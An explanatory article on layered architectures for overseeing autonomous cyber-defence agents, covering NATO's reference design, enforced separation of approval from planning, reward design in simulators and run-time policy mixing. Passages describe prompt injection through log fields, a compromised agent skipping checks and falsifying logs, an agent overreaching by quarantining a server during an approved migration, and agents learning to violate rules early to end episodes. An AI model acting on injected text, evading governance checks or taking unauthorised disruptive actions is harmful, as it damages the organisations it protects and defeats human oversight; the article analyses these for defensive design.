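# Layered Architectures for Human Oversight and Ethical Governance of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents

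## Autonomous cyber-defence agents and the three-layer design

An autonomous cyber-defence agent is a program that observes a computer network, chooses a response when it finds signs of an attack, and can carry out that response itself, for instance by disconnecting a laptop from the network or locking a user's account. Older security software mostly raises alarms for people to act on. Because an agent can act on its own, its mistakes can take down a bank's website, just as an attack can. Some designers therefore divide the system into a layer that chooses responses, a layer that checks each choice against stated limits, and a layer through which people approve, supervise and stop the agent.

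### Playbooks and agents

Many organisations run a security operations centre (SOC), the team and systems that monitor the network and handle incidents. Sensors on machines, mail servers and login services send it alerts. Some are false positives, where a detector mistook legitimate activity for an attack, and staff have to sort these from the rest. Microsoft's *Autonomous AI Cyberattacks*, a November 2026 blog post by an employee and not an official framework, describes the usual human-paced sequence, in which staff collect an alert, add background information, assign it, investigate it, decide on containment and run a playbook.

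Containment is a response that limits an attack's spread. Isolating an infected machine keeps the intruder away from its neighbours, and revoking a credential (a password, key or token) makes a stolen login useless. Neither step repairs any damage, and both temporarily deny legitimate users a machine or login, but containment is useful because it can come early. *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023) uses HermeticWiper to illustrate what happens when containment lags behind detection. Russia launched this malware, which leaves computers unable to start, against Ukraine on the eve of the February 2022 invasion. Engineers had analysed the code and published the means to recognise it within hours, but it was still disabling Ukrainian computers at least a month into the war.

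A playbook is a prepared sequence of response steps for one kind of incident. A phishing playbook might delete the email from every mailbox and reset the password of anyone who clicked the link. Software can run these steps in seconds, but it has no discretion, because the person who wrote the playbook decided months earlier what should happen when its condition is met. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) distinguishes automation from agents by this discretion. Traditional automation executes actions that people have already approved, while an agent weighs the context and chooses among several permissible responses. In this account, the distinction does not depend on speed or the underlying technique.

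Their definition also requires that no person authorise the action at the time. A wider definition counts any program that can choose a response and carry it out, even if someone must approve it first. This is more convenient for systems that operators can switch between advising and acting.

There are two kinds of autonomous cyber-defence agent. One is trained by reinforcement learning, usually in a simulated network. *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Oesch, 2024) explains this as learning a "policy", a mapping from situations to actions that earns the highest numerical reward. The other is built around a large language model that reads and reasons about alerts and logs as text, and calls software tools to look things up or to act.

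### NATO's reference architecture

The most detailed early blueprint came from a NATO research group, IST-152, which began work in 2016. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2018, revised 2019) considers what should defend a single military platform, such as a vehicle, a vessel or a drone, when malware has infected at least one of its computers or the crew suspects that it has. The enemy may also be jamming the platform's radio.

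The group proposes putting a software agent on board, for two reasons. First, experts are scarce. A vehicle's crew will seldom have the skill or time to fight malware, and a drone has no crew. Second, conventional defence relies on sending data to a remote centre, where analysts and powerful tools find the malware and direct the repair, so it fails if the communications link is lost. Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, adds that sophisticated malware may cut or spoof the link early in an attack, so that the remote defender sees nothing or sees false data. He applies both reasons to civilian machines such as self-driving cars, which may need a response within seconds or less.

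These arguments do not apply equally to an office network. The shortage of experts matters just as much there. Severed links are the stronger reason for leaving people out altogether, but they are a problem there only in bad cases, because an ordinary company can usually reach its own SOC.

The architecture gives the agent five functions.

*Sensing and world state identification* gathers data from the agent's surroundings and the agent itself, then compares it with patterns the agent has learned. When it detects a problematic pattern, such as a compromise, it triggers the next function.

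In *planning and action selection*, a planner draws on a repertoire of responses to propose one or more plans. A selector then evaluates them against the agent's goals and practical constraints, such as how the defenders have configured the machine. It removes steps that do not fit and adds preparatory or precautionary ones to produce an executable plan. When there is too little time for this, Kott allows the agent to use simple rules of the form "if this condition, then this action".

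*Collaboration and negotiation* lets the agent consult other agents or a central command post when it cannot reach a satisfactory conclusion alone. They exchange data and negotiate until they have a consistent answer. Messages may reveal the agent to the malware, so it sometimes has to work without communicating.

*Action execution* carries out the steps in order and separately monitors whether each step finished and what effect it had. The agent adjusts the plan if a step has any status other than "done" or an unwelcome effect.

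*Learning and knowledge improvement* uses the agent's experience to make it more effective. Kott and colleagues consider such learning unavoidable because enemy malware keeps changing.

Kott distinguishes the agent from earlier tools by calling it "a doer, not merely a watcher". The NATO group concedes that the agent's actions may "break" a friendly computer, disable important software or destroy data, and that nobody can guarantee otherwise. In a military setting, they argue, commanders must balance that risk against the death or destruction that inaction would allow. Rules of engagement govern destructive actions and confine them to the computer where the agent resides. A remote controller can also observe, direct and modify the agent, but only while the radio link is working. However, the selector that weighs plans against constraints is itself part of the agent, and most of the group's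 report treats the agent as one monolithic piece of software.

### Three layers and one alert

A layered design separates these restraints from the agent's planning. The layer names come from a Ugandan study, and each layer is best defined by its inputs and outputs.

| Layer | What enters | What leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Decision layer | Alerts, logs, facts about machines and accounts | A proposed response and the evidence for it |
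| Governance layer | The proposal, the stated limits, the circumstances that bear on them | A ruling: allow, change, escalate or block |
| Oversight layer | Escalated proposals, warnings, records of past actions | Approvals, refusals, revised limits, orders to stop |

Suppose a sensor reports at 2:10 a.m. that a payroll clerk's laptop is trying to log in to one server after another. The decision layer checks the clerk's account and finds a sign-in from another country an hour earlier. It compares waiting for more evidence, isolating the laptop, and revoking the account's sessions, then proposes the last two together and attaches its findings.

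The governance layer assesses the two steps separately. It approves isolating the laptop because the laptop is an ordinary office machine and isolation is easy to undo, and a component with the necessary permissions carries this out at once. The layer escalates the step involving the account, which also starts the payroll run at six, because the limits reserve anything that affects payroll for a person.

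The on-call analyst in the oversight layer now receives a message with the proposed revocation, the reasons for it and its likely effect on payroll. She approves the revocation and arranges for a colleague to start the payroll run by hand. Both outcomes return to the decision layer as new observations, and the log records the proposal, the rulings and her approval.

Other designs divide the same work differently. The Microsoft post separates reading, reasoning, deciding and acting. Language models may supply analysis, but decisions follow fixed policy, and the system can execute only responses on an approved list. *Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security* (2026) uses its governance layer to set which containment steps need human approval, which data the agents may read, what they must log, and who is accountable for the final decision. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous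 Agent Systems* (2026) has four layers, including a sealed environment for running code and a separate judge model that checks whether a proposed action fits the assigned task. The number of layers is a matter of convenience, but these designs share the principle that the component proposing an action should not make the final decision on whether it happens.

Lohn and colleagues asked government and outside experts what a trustworthy system would need, and several answers describe what the oversight layer must let people do. Operators need enough accurate data to know what is going on, and they need to be able to redirect or terminate the system. They also need logs of its decisions and reasons to review afterwards, because the agent may well work faster than anyone can follow.

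### Where the human stands

With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve an action before the agent takes it. With a *human on the loop*, the agent acts while a person watches and can intervene. With a *human out of the loop*, the agent acts and nobody can intervene at the time. People set its limits beforehand and may review the results later.

These terms describe individual actions better than agents. In the payroll case, the analyst was in the loop for the revocation. For the isolation, she was on the loop if she was watching the screen and out of the loop if the message woke her. NATO's agent moves between these conditions as its radio link drops and returns, regardless of what its operators prefer.

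People still govern a system when they are "out of the loop". Yazdinejad and colleagues describe them as exercising authority at the design stage, where they approve the architecture and its constraints, rather than authorising individual responses. This gives them control, but it depends on the designers having foreseen the situation. The label "on the loop" is more misleading because it suggests that the person watching can prevent an action, when they may not be able to. If an agent isolates a server in under a second, the person at the console can reverse the step but could not have stopped it.

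### Logical and enforced separation

The same three-layer diagram can describe two different systems. In the first, a single program contains all three layers. The code that picks a response calls a routine that checks it, and if that routine returns "escalate", another routine messages an analyst. This separation is logical, meaning it comes from how the programmers organised their code. In the second system, each layer runs as a separate process with its own credentials, under different administrators, so the person who can retrain the agent cannot also loosen its limits. The operating system and the network's access controls enforce this separation, whatever the agent's code does.

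The single-program design and the enforced design handle honest mistakes about equally well. If an agent wrongly proposes to revoke the payroll account, both apply the same rule. The designs differ when an attacker takes over the agent. Inside a single program, the attacker can skip the checking routine, rewrite the limits in memory, use the stored credentials directly and leave a false log. In the enforced design, the agent holds no credential that can isolate a machine. It can only submit proposals to a process it cannot alter, and the component that acts accepts commands only from that process, so an attacker can submit a false proposal but cannot forge its approval.

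An attacker may not need to break into a program that uses a language model. In a prompt injection, someone plants text in the data the model reads, and the model treats it as an instruction. Cyber-defence agents are badly exposed to this because their work involves reading a lot of material written by attackers. The Microsoft post gives the example of an instruction hidden in a log field. Such an instruction must never cause a device to be isolated, so the post's design keeps authorisation outside the language model. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* makes the same argument for isolating agents at the operating-system level. Attackers can get round access controls in the software layer by manipulating meaning, but operating-system isolation, such as file permissions, works independently of the agent's language processing.

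The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives similar advice. It describes a hypothetical agent that installs software updates and has broad write access. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both because its permissions allow both. The guidance recommends giving each agent its own cryptographic identity, dividing duties among agents, and preventing agents from changing their own privileges or writing to logs. It also recommends a central policy decision for each action, because an attacker could exploit a stale "allow" if the system checked permissions only at start-up. It compares a compromised agent to an insider threat.

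Enforcement can still fail if the governance layer relies on the agent for its information, because it will correctly apply its rules to any false information the agent supplies. The layer therefore needs some independent view of the network. An attacker who controls the agent can also still do whatever the rules permit, such as isolating healthy laptops one after another. Enforcement complicates ordinary operation too, because each action waits for another process and somebody has to manage the extra keys. If the governance service fails, the agent must either stop responding to threats or respond unchecked.

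### The migration incident

The next case is a hypothetical scenario in which nobody has compromised anything. It comes from *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026), a framework for limiting what autonomous cyber-defence agents may do.

An agent monitoring a critical application server is authorised to take reversible containment steps on its own. It observes mass file renaming, which is often a sign of ransomware, because ransomware encrypts files to extort payment for the key and tends to rename each file it encrypts. The agent isolates the server from the network, ends the open sessions and freezes a service account, which a program uses to sign in to other systems. But the renaming was part of a bulk file migration that the organisation had approved, and the quarantine disrupts a service that customers use.

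The agent's inference was defensible. Had the renaming been ransomware, the same three steps would have been right, and more files would have been lost with every minute of delay. But neither the decision layer nor the governance layer had information about the scheduled migration. In Kang and colleagues' account, the declared limits did not include the migration window. Enforced separation would therefore not have helped, because even a fully independent process applying those limits would have allowed the isolation. An analyst with the power of approval might have known about the migration, or telephoned someone who did, but this would have introduced the delay that automatic containment is meant to avoid.

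In July 2024, a faulty update from the security vendor CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Kang and colleagues cite the outage as evidence that defensive software can itself interrupt services, though they note that it was not an agent's false positive.

### How far deployment has gone

In June 2023 Lohn and colleagues found that no autonomous cyber-defence system was in operational use, and in April 2024 Oesch wrote that such agents were "still not used in practice". Both were writing mainly about agents trained by reinforcement learning, and defence ministries still fund research on them. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) describes a collaboration that British, American and Canadian defence research bodies formalised in 2024. The collaboration's stated goal is fully autonomous defence, and its work so far has focused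 on demonstrating concepts for military platforms.

Commercial products have reached SOCs sooner, largely as assistants. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) lists Microsoft Security Copilot, Exabeam Copilot and Cymulate AI Copilot among the systems that help staff sort phishing reports, analyse intelligence about attackers and respond to incidents. Some vendors now offer more autonomy in narrow areas. In July 2026, SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) announced a generally available agent designed to contain high-confidence threats to Microsoft 365 and Google accounts by itself, though the announcement is not evidence that the agent works well.

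Cyber-defence systems act unattended in 2026, but mostly in narrow cases. Yazdinejad and colleagues distinguish three levels: playbooks that run at machine speed, which are current practice; adaptive responses within tight constraints, which are emerging; and fully agentic systems, which they judged in July to be largely conceptual or at an early stage. In October, Kang and colleagues also did not regard fully unattended defence as ordinary practice.

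Defenders are under pressure to give these agents more autonomy. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-assisted detection is easy to trust. AI-led containment isn't* (2026) cites a survey in which 91% of security practitioners said they planned to give AI more autonomy in 2027, though the article is sponsored content and respondents could report a plan without committing to it. Attackers' use of AI is a better reason for more autonomy. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's bulletin *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) records numerous incidents across American government and critical infrastructure in which intruders used language-model tools to work faster and at greater scale.

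CISA also co-authored the May guidance, which tells organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Isolating a critical server hardly qualifies. Yet *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that by December the agency was urging quicker containment and advance authorisation. The two positions are just about compatible, because advance authorisation can also go to a human, such as a night-shift analyst with standing permission to isolate a server.

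## The decision layer and the values built into it

The decision layer has to rank its possible responses, and every ranking implies a judgement about what matters more, such as keeping a server online or keeping an intruder out of it. An agent trained by reinforcement learning gets that judgement mainly from the reward, the number it learns to maximise. An agent built on a language model gets it from its written instructions and the model's earlier training.

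### How a learned defender chooses

A learning agent makes many mistakes before it improves, so researchers train it in a simulator. They often use the Cyber Operations Research Gym (CybORG), the open-source simulator behind a series of public competitions called the CAGE challenges. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) focuses on CAGE 2, in which a defending program protects a small company network against an attacking program.

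*Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) describes a network of 13 machines. Five are in a user subnet, four in an enterprise subnet and four in an operational subnet, which contains the attacker's final target. Firewalls force the attacker to work through the subnets in that order.

At each step, the agent receives a 52-bit observation, with four bits summarising each machine's condition and any sign of an intruder. Some intrusions go undetected, so the agent's view is partial. It then picks one of 145 actions. It can analyse a machine, remove a malicious process, restore a machine from a clean copy, set up a decoy service to mislead the attacker, monitor the network, or do nothing. *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (2023) notes that even well-chosen actions sometimes fail, which adds some realism. The attacker also moves, and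 the agent receives its reward before the next step begins.

The agent's policy, written π(a | o), gives the probability of each action a after an observation o. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a loss 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as a loss now. Mathematicians call the whole setup a partially observable Markov decision process.

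In *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) trained their agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). With this standard algorithm, an agent plays many games, and actions that turned out better than expected become slightly more probable. Each agent trained for 500,000 steps, or 2,500 games of 200 steps.

### What the CAGE 2 reward leaves out

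Mujtaba and colleagues give the reward for a single step as:

reward = −0.1 × (compromised hosts − 1) − compromised servers − restore − 10 × impact

Hosts are ordinary computers. "Restore" equals 1 if the agent restored any machine in that step, and "impact" equals 1 if the attacker carried out its final, disruptive action. Each is otherwise 0. If the attacker holds three ordinary computers and one server while the agent restores a machine, the reward is −0.2 − 1 − 1 = −2.2. If the attacker also disrupts the operational server in that step, the reward falls to −12.2. The best possible reward is 0.

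Under these weights, restoring a machine carries a penalty of 1, and a compromised laptop carries a penalty of 0.1 per step. If the attacker goes no further, restoring the laptop is worthwhile only when it would otherwise have stayed compromised for more than ten steps. A hospital or a bank seems unlikely to choose that figure deliberately. Bates and colleagues object to such rewards partly because they create arbitrary numerical equivalences like this one.

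The restore penalty represents the disruption to ordinary users, but it is the same for an idle laptop and a busy payroll server. *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (2025) notes that restoring is the only defensive action that carries a penalty. Removing a process therefore carries none, although removing the wrong one can stop an application that people are using. The formula also counts compromised servers without regard to their contents, so a compromised server full of medical records carries the same penalty as one with no sensitive data.

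A later challenge, CAGE 4, measures disruption more directly. It simulates ordinary users, and *Multi-Agent Actor-Critics in Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2024) lists a penalty for each time those users cannot do their work or connect to a compromised service. An agent trained on that reward is at least penalised for the disruption it causes.

Better weights would not have prevented the migration incident, in which an agent mistook an approved bulk file migration for ransomware. The 52-bit observation cannot record that a change was approved. If a migration and a ransomware attack produce the same observation, the policy must give the same action probabilities in both cases, regardless of the reward used to train it.

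Designers may try to fix a crude reward by adding more terms. Bates and colleagues tested whether such "dense" rewards, which combine many penalties, work better than "sparse" ones, which respond only to a few important states. They trained 25 agents on each reward and ran each through 1,000 test games. The most successful sparse reward in CAGE 2 gave one point for each step in which the attacker was still in the user subnet and no machine was compromised, with no penalty for restoring.

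Agents trained on this reward had an average of 1.29 compromised machines per step, compared with 1.41 for agents trained on the standard reward. The attacker gained privileged access in the operational subnet 0.33 times per game instead of 8.12, and in the enterprise subnet 1.31 times instead of 21.80. Restoring a machine carried no penalty, but the agents still did it less often, probably because each restore uses up a turn.

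Bates and colleagues recommend sparse rewards as the default, but their CAGE 2 results are mixed. The attacker disrupted the operational server 0.28 times per game under the sparse reward and 0.03 times under the standard one. In the worst 5% of cases, the sparse agents averaged 3.11 compromised machines, compared with 2.02 for the standard agents. An operator who mainly wants to protect the operational server might reasonably prefer the standard reward.

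They also warn against a reward that penalises only disaster. As the agent improves, disasters become rare, so it has less to learn from. In CAGE 2 this reward produced the weakest agents, with an average of 2.77 compromised machines.

### Planners built on language models

A language-model planner writes its next step as text, which other software converts into a command, and it needs no reward function of its own. It can also handle fifty machines being added to the network overnight, whereas a neural network built for 52 inputs cannot accept more. However, language models are unreliable at tasks such as finding the shortest route from an intruder to a critical server in a large table of connections.

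*Enhancing Cloud Network Resilience via a Robust LLM-Empowered Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Peng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents CyberOps-Bots, a system that combines a planner with learned agents to avoid this weakness. Ordinary software calculates the distances and counts, then puts them into a written summary. Qwen3-8B, a small language model, reasons about the summary and recent attacks held in memory, and can then act on a machine itself or send a learned agent to one subnet.

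The four kinds of learned agent are *Fortify*, which patches vulnerable machines; *Recover*, which reconnects isolated ones; *Purge*, which resets and patches infected ones; and *Block*, which isolates machines in the attacker's path. Each trained separately on a reward that emphasises its own task. The general reward counts an isolated machine as abnormal, like a compromised one, so an agent can't easily earn a high reward by disconnecting everything.

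Peng and colleagues tested the system on simulated networks of 30 to 450 machines. On a 30-machine network that changed continually, the system kept an average of 91% of machines healthy, meaning neither compromised nor isolated, compared with 84% for the best of five purely learned systems. The planner took 335 to 366 milliseconds per decision, while the learned systems averaged 72 to 142. The planner's delay is noticeable for software but shorter than the time an analyst would need to read the alert.

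Errors are more worrying than the delay. About 8.9% of the planner's reasoning contained a statement that contradicted the facts it had received or broke the required format. Further reasoning corrected most of these, leaving 0.71% of final answers faulty. At three decisions a second, that is still about one faulty answer every 50 seconds. Badly formatted answers would probably fail harmlessly, but a well-formed command based on a false fact would not.

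Peng and colleagues also told the planner in plain language to put the availability of the server subnet first. The share of healthy machines there rose from 84.8% to 91.1%. The defence lasted slightly less time, 95.9 of 100 steps instead of 98.9, and the planner's reasoning showed it accepting more risk elsewhere. So an operator can change this agent's priorities with a sentence, without retraining it. An attacker might do the same through prompt injection, a danger that Peng and colleagues acknowledge but do not study.

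### Penalties for unethical actions

The simplest way to build a value into a learned agent is to subtract points when it violates that value. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) gives an unusually clear example from a video game. The agent loses 10 points for each violation, such as killing a harmless animal for food when it could have farmed. In one version, the first violation also ends the game. In another, the fourth violation ends it. In the mildest version, the agent only loses the points and the game continues.

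An agent will take a penalised action if the gain is larger than the penalty. Suppose disconnecting a hospital's records server would prevent 15 points of damage and the penalty for cutting off a clinical service is 10. Disconnecting has a net gain of 5 points, so training favours it. If the designer raises the penalty to 20, the agent will leave the server connected even when a real attack would cause those 15 points of damage.

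Ending the game after a violation could encourage violations in CAGE 2. Rewards there are never above zero, as *Beyond CAGE* (2022) explains, so an agent whose game ends early avoids all its later losses. Unless the penalty outweighed those losses, the agent could learn to commit a violation as soon as possible.

Penalties also require a way to detect violations. In the game, software compares the state before and after each step to see whether an animal has died, because the game's achievement flags miss repeated killings. A network has no equally simple test for whether a disconnected service was in legitimate use.

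*Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Ethical Cybersecurity in Uganda* (Adabara, Sadiq and colleagues, 2025), which gave the three layers their names, combines reinforcement learning with an explicit ethical governance layer and human oversight. The researchers wanted a system that organisations could run without specialised hardware. They simulated five nodes that mirror parts of Uganda's digital infrastructure, with legitimate traffic, phishing, ransomware and denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service with requests. Their agent used Q-learning within "clearly defined ethical constraints", and people could audit its actions.

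Q-learning keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the long-run reward for taking action a in situation s. After each step it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The term in brackets is the reward r just received, plus the discounted value of the best action a′ in the new situation s′, minus the old estimate. The learning rate η determines how far the estimate moves. The simplest form of the method stores the estimates in a table, which suits a five-node network. In CAGE 2, 52 bits allow about 4.5 quadrillion different observations, too many for a table, so agents there use neural networks instead.

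Adabara and colleagues report that their agent detected 100% of attacks with no false positives and complied fully with its ethical constraints. The baseline, a traditional rule-based system, detected 70% of attacks and had 15% false positives.

These results show that the agent learned its simulated environment very well. They are much weaker evidence about the ethical layer, because the comparison changes the learning method and the governance together. Only a test of the same agent without the layer could separate their effects. Detection and false-positive rates also measure whether the agent recognised an attack, not whether its response was proportionate. Full compliance on five nodes could come from a penalty, which reduces the agent's reward for forbidden actions, or from a filter, which makes those actions unavailable. The two would differ most under an attack so severe that breaking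 a rule would gain the agent more reward than the penalty removes.

Adabara, Sadiq, Shuaibu and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Governance for Healthcare Cybersecurity*, tested an agent with a built-in matrix of ethical rules on more than 280,000 network events. They report an ethical compliance rate of 0.99 and a decision time of 35 milliseconds, but no compliance rate for the baseline systems. Two of the paper's peer reviewers, Anjali Bhadre and Harshvardhan Ghongade, asked them to state which baseline the comparisons used or remove the comparisons. The 0.99 is also a little odd, because the paper describes the rules as a mandatory stage in every decision, and rules that block non-compliant actions should give a rate of 1.

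### Mixing two policies at run time

With a penalty, a change of priorities means training the agent again. Mujtaba and colleagues leave the trained agent alone and adjust its choices as it runs, a method they call test-time policy shaping. They combine its reward-driven policy with a second policy that represents the operator's values:

policy = (1 − α) × reward policy + α × value policy

The number α lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the agent follows the reward policy alone, and at 1 it follows the value policy alone.

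Suppose an agent finds malware on a database server and has three options.

| Action | Reward policy | Value policy | Mixture at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the server | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Remove the malware | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Monitor | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The value policy favours removing the malware because the server can stay online. Removal is also the most probable action in the mixture, as it is whenever α exceeds one third. But an agent that samples from the mixture will still restore the server 35% of the time, and even at α = 1 it would do so 10% of the time. Always taking the most probable action would avoid this, but a sufficiently confident reward policy could still outweigh the value policy. Shaping therefore changes how likely an action is but cannot guarantee that it is prevented. To rule out restoring that server, an operator needs a hard limit in the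 governance layer.

Mujtaba and colleagues build the value policy by scoring each action on how much it would protect certain servers at that moment. They then make the action's probability proportional to e^(−d), where d is the distance between its score and the best attainable one. Because e^(−d) is never zero, every action has some chance of being chosen.

The values come from a standard trio in information security: confidentiality (keeping data from unauthorised readers), integrity (preventing unauthorised changes) and availability (keeping services working for legitimate users). Mujtaba and colleagues started from a 16-machine version of CAGE 2 that other researchers had modified to include an authentication server, a database server and a public-facing web server, then built larger networks of 31, 46 and 61 machines. Confidentiality depends on the authentication and database servers,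 integrity on the authentication and web servers, and availability on all three. The reward ignores these servers, which creates a deliberate conflict between the reward and the operator's values. The experiments found that the reward-driven agent failed to protect the servers, but that failure was largely built into the design.

The experiments compared mixing with reward shaping, which adds a bonus during training whenever an action serves the chosen value. They also included an adaptive version of mixing, which sets α to 1 when the agent observes harm to one of the relevant servers and to 0 otherwise.

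One of the team's measures is the share of steps in which the agent chose an action that served the value. This was 0% for the reward-driven agent, 50 to 53% at α = 0.5 and 100% at α = 1, with little change as the network grew. The nearly linear rise, which Mujtaba and colleagues present as a result, mostly follows from the formula. Sampling from a half-and-half mixture is equivalent to tossing a coin at every step to choose which policy to follow, whatever the size of the network.

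Their "resilience drop" is more informative. It measures the harm to the three kinds of server, weighted 0.6 for confidentiality and 0.2 each for integrity and availability, so a lower score is better. The table gives the results against an attacker that wanders through the network looking for those servers.

| Value protected | Machines | Reward only | Reward shaping | Mixing, α = 0.5 | Adaptive mixing |
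|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | 16 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Confidentiality | 61 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Integrity | 16 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Integrity | 61 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Availability | 16 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Availability | 61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

On the small network, reward shaping protects confidentiality at least as well as mixing, protects availability clearly better, and sacrifices less of the ordinary reward. On the largest network, reward shaping no longer protects availability at all, while mixing still does. Mujtaba and colleagues suspect that the training bonus becomes too rare to learn from as the number of possible actions grows, from 178 on 16 machines to 673 on 61.

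Integrity appears to fail in every column, partly because of the weights. On the small network, the adaptive agent reduced harm to integrity to nearly zero within 20 steps, but it left the database server undefended, and harm to confidentiality dominates the combined score.

Protecting these servers takes effort away from the rest of the network. With 61 machines, the reward-driven agent scored −2,358 on the ordinary reward. The adaptive agent scored −4,332 when it protected confidentiality and −17,074 when it protected availability. An agent that only monitored the network scored −9,248. By this measure, protecting availability left the rest of the network worse off than no defence at all. These totals are safest to read as a ranking, because some of them are lower than the published formula allows. At α = 1 the availability agent scored −47,764, but even 61 compromised servers, with a restore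 and an impact at each of the 500 steps, should give a score of only about −36,000.

Mujtaba and colleagues call the adaptive version balanced and practical. That description seems fair for confidentiality but too favourable for availability on a large network. When the attacker targets the relevant servers, the adaptive version does little better than a fixed α of 0.5. It helps mainly when the attacker ignores those servers. In that case, on 16 machines with confidentiality as the value, it scored −731, almost the same as the reward-driven agent's −729, while the fixed mixture scored −804. It switches only after the agent has observed harm, so it responds one step late.

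The switch also relies on the agent's own observations. In the migration incident, the agent would have mistaken the mass renaming for harm to an important server and handed full control to the value policy. With availability as its value, that policy might have chosen a milder response than isolation, but it would still have acted as if a healthy server had ransomware.

Mixing does make decisions easier to audit. If the system records α and both sets of probabilities, an investigator can calculate whether the value policy changed a particular decision. Reward shaping does not allow this comparison, because training blends the bonus and the ordinary reward into the same neural network.

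### From simulators to real networks

All these numbers come from simulations. In *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) draw on a workshop of 25 specialists to explain why an agent may do worse on a real network. They distinguish a virtualisation gap, where the simulated machines, users and attackers differ from real ones, from a modelling gap, where the observations, actions, time steps and rewards misrepresent the task. They do not consider the choice of learning algorithm the main obstacle.

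Faults in the CAGE 2 simulator can mislead an agent. *CybORG++* (2024) found that several defensive actions did not work as intended, that only some kinds of break-in reliably triggered the penalty, and that observations sometimes missed break-ins they should have shown. An agent can score well by learning these quirks, but what it learns is useless elsewhere. Bates and colleagues avoided these faults by using MiniCAGE, a corrected version of the simulator.

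The attackers are another weakness. CAGE 2 supplies three, each with a fixed strategy. Mujtaba and colleagues added new ones and tested their agents against some not used in training, but these also followed scripts. Hicks and colleagues warn that simple, predictable attackers produce brittle defences.

The usual score can also miss a compromise that begins and ends within one simulator step. If two machines are already compromised, and an attacker compromises a third that the agent cleans before the step ends, the score records two. Bates and colleagues count the highest number compromised at any point in the step, which is three. This requires complete knowledge of the network, so it can help researchers evaluate an agent but cannot guide one on a real network.

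They also varied whether the attacker or the defender moved first in Yawning Titan, a more abstract simulator, on networks of 2 to 50 machines. When the attacker always moved first, agents trained on their best sparse reward left an average of 0.90 machines compromised. When the order was random, so the attacker sometimes moved twice in a row, the average rose to 4.50. With a conventional dense reward, the average rose from 5.65 to 13.24. Real attackers do not take turns, so results from a fixed order are probably too optimistic.

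The better sparse rewards beat the dense ones under every order of play, which suggests that rankings carry over more reliably than scores. But rankings can reverse as a network grows. On availability, for example, reward shaping fell behind mixing. Sixty-one machines is still a small network. The simulator of Mujtaba and colleagues adds about 11 actions per machine, so an agent defending a company with 5,000 machines would have some 55,000 possible actions. CyberOps-Bots reduces this problem by giving each learned agent only one subnet, but its largest test had 450 machines.

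Leaving realistic users out of the simulator is the omission most damaging to the values in this section. Hicks and colleagues point out that, without them, an agent may learn to stop attacks in ways that badly disrupt normal traffic. They advise developers to start by writing down the organisation's operational requirements and the mistakes a defender is likely to make, such as classifying harmless activity as malware. Developers should then check the simulator against real or emulated software. To prepare an agent for something like the migration incident, developers would need to include large, approved file moves in the simulated users' routine and show the agent the schedule of planned changes.

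## Limits the governance layer fixes in advance

A limit that people set beforehand in the governance layer can guarantee that an agent will never disconnect a hospital's records server, which training cannot do. A program has to be able to evaluate the limit, so it should be a rule such as "isolate at most five machines an hour without asking" rather than "act responsibly".

### Ethical duties as checks

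"Ethical" here refers to duties that a careful human responder would also have. A response should be proportionate to the threat, disrupt people no more than necessary, avoid harming outsiders, respect privacy and treat users fairly. These duties are fairly easy to check when they depend on a recorded fact, such as who owns a machine, but much harder when they depend on a forecast, such as what the attacker will do next.

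Proportionality means that a response should not do more harm than it prevents. The simplest check is a cap on how many machines or users the agent may affect. Kang and colleagues illustrate the need for one with a hypothetical agent that protects logins. A clock drifts after maintenance, so the time-based one-time codes that staff use to sign in stop working. The agent mistakes the burst of failed logins for an attacker trying stolen passwords and revokes the whole organisation's credentials. With a cap of 20 accounts an hour, it would have locked out 20 people and then had to ask for approval. The cap needs a time period because an agent limited to 20 accounts per action could act again a minute later.

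A cap is still a crude measure of proportionality. It limits harm without weighing it against the benefit, so it would hold up an agent that urgently needs to isolate 200 infected laptops. It also counts a payroll server and a spare laptop as one machine each. An organisation can give them different weights, but then somebody has to decide how much more the server matters.

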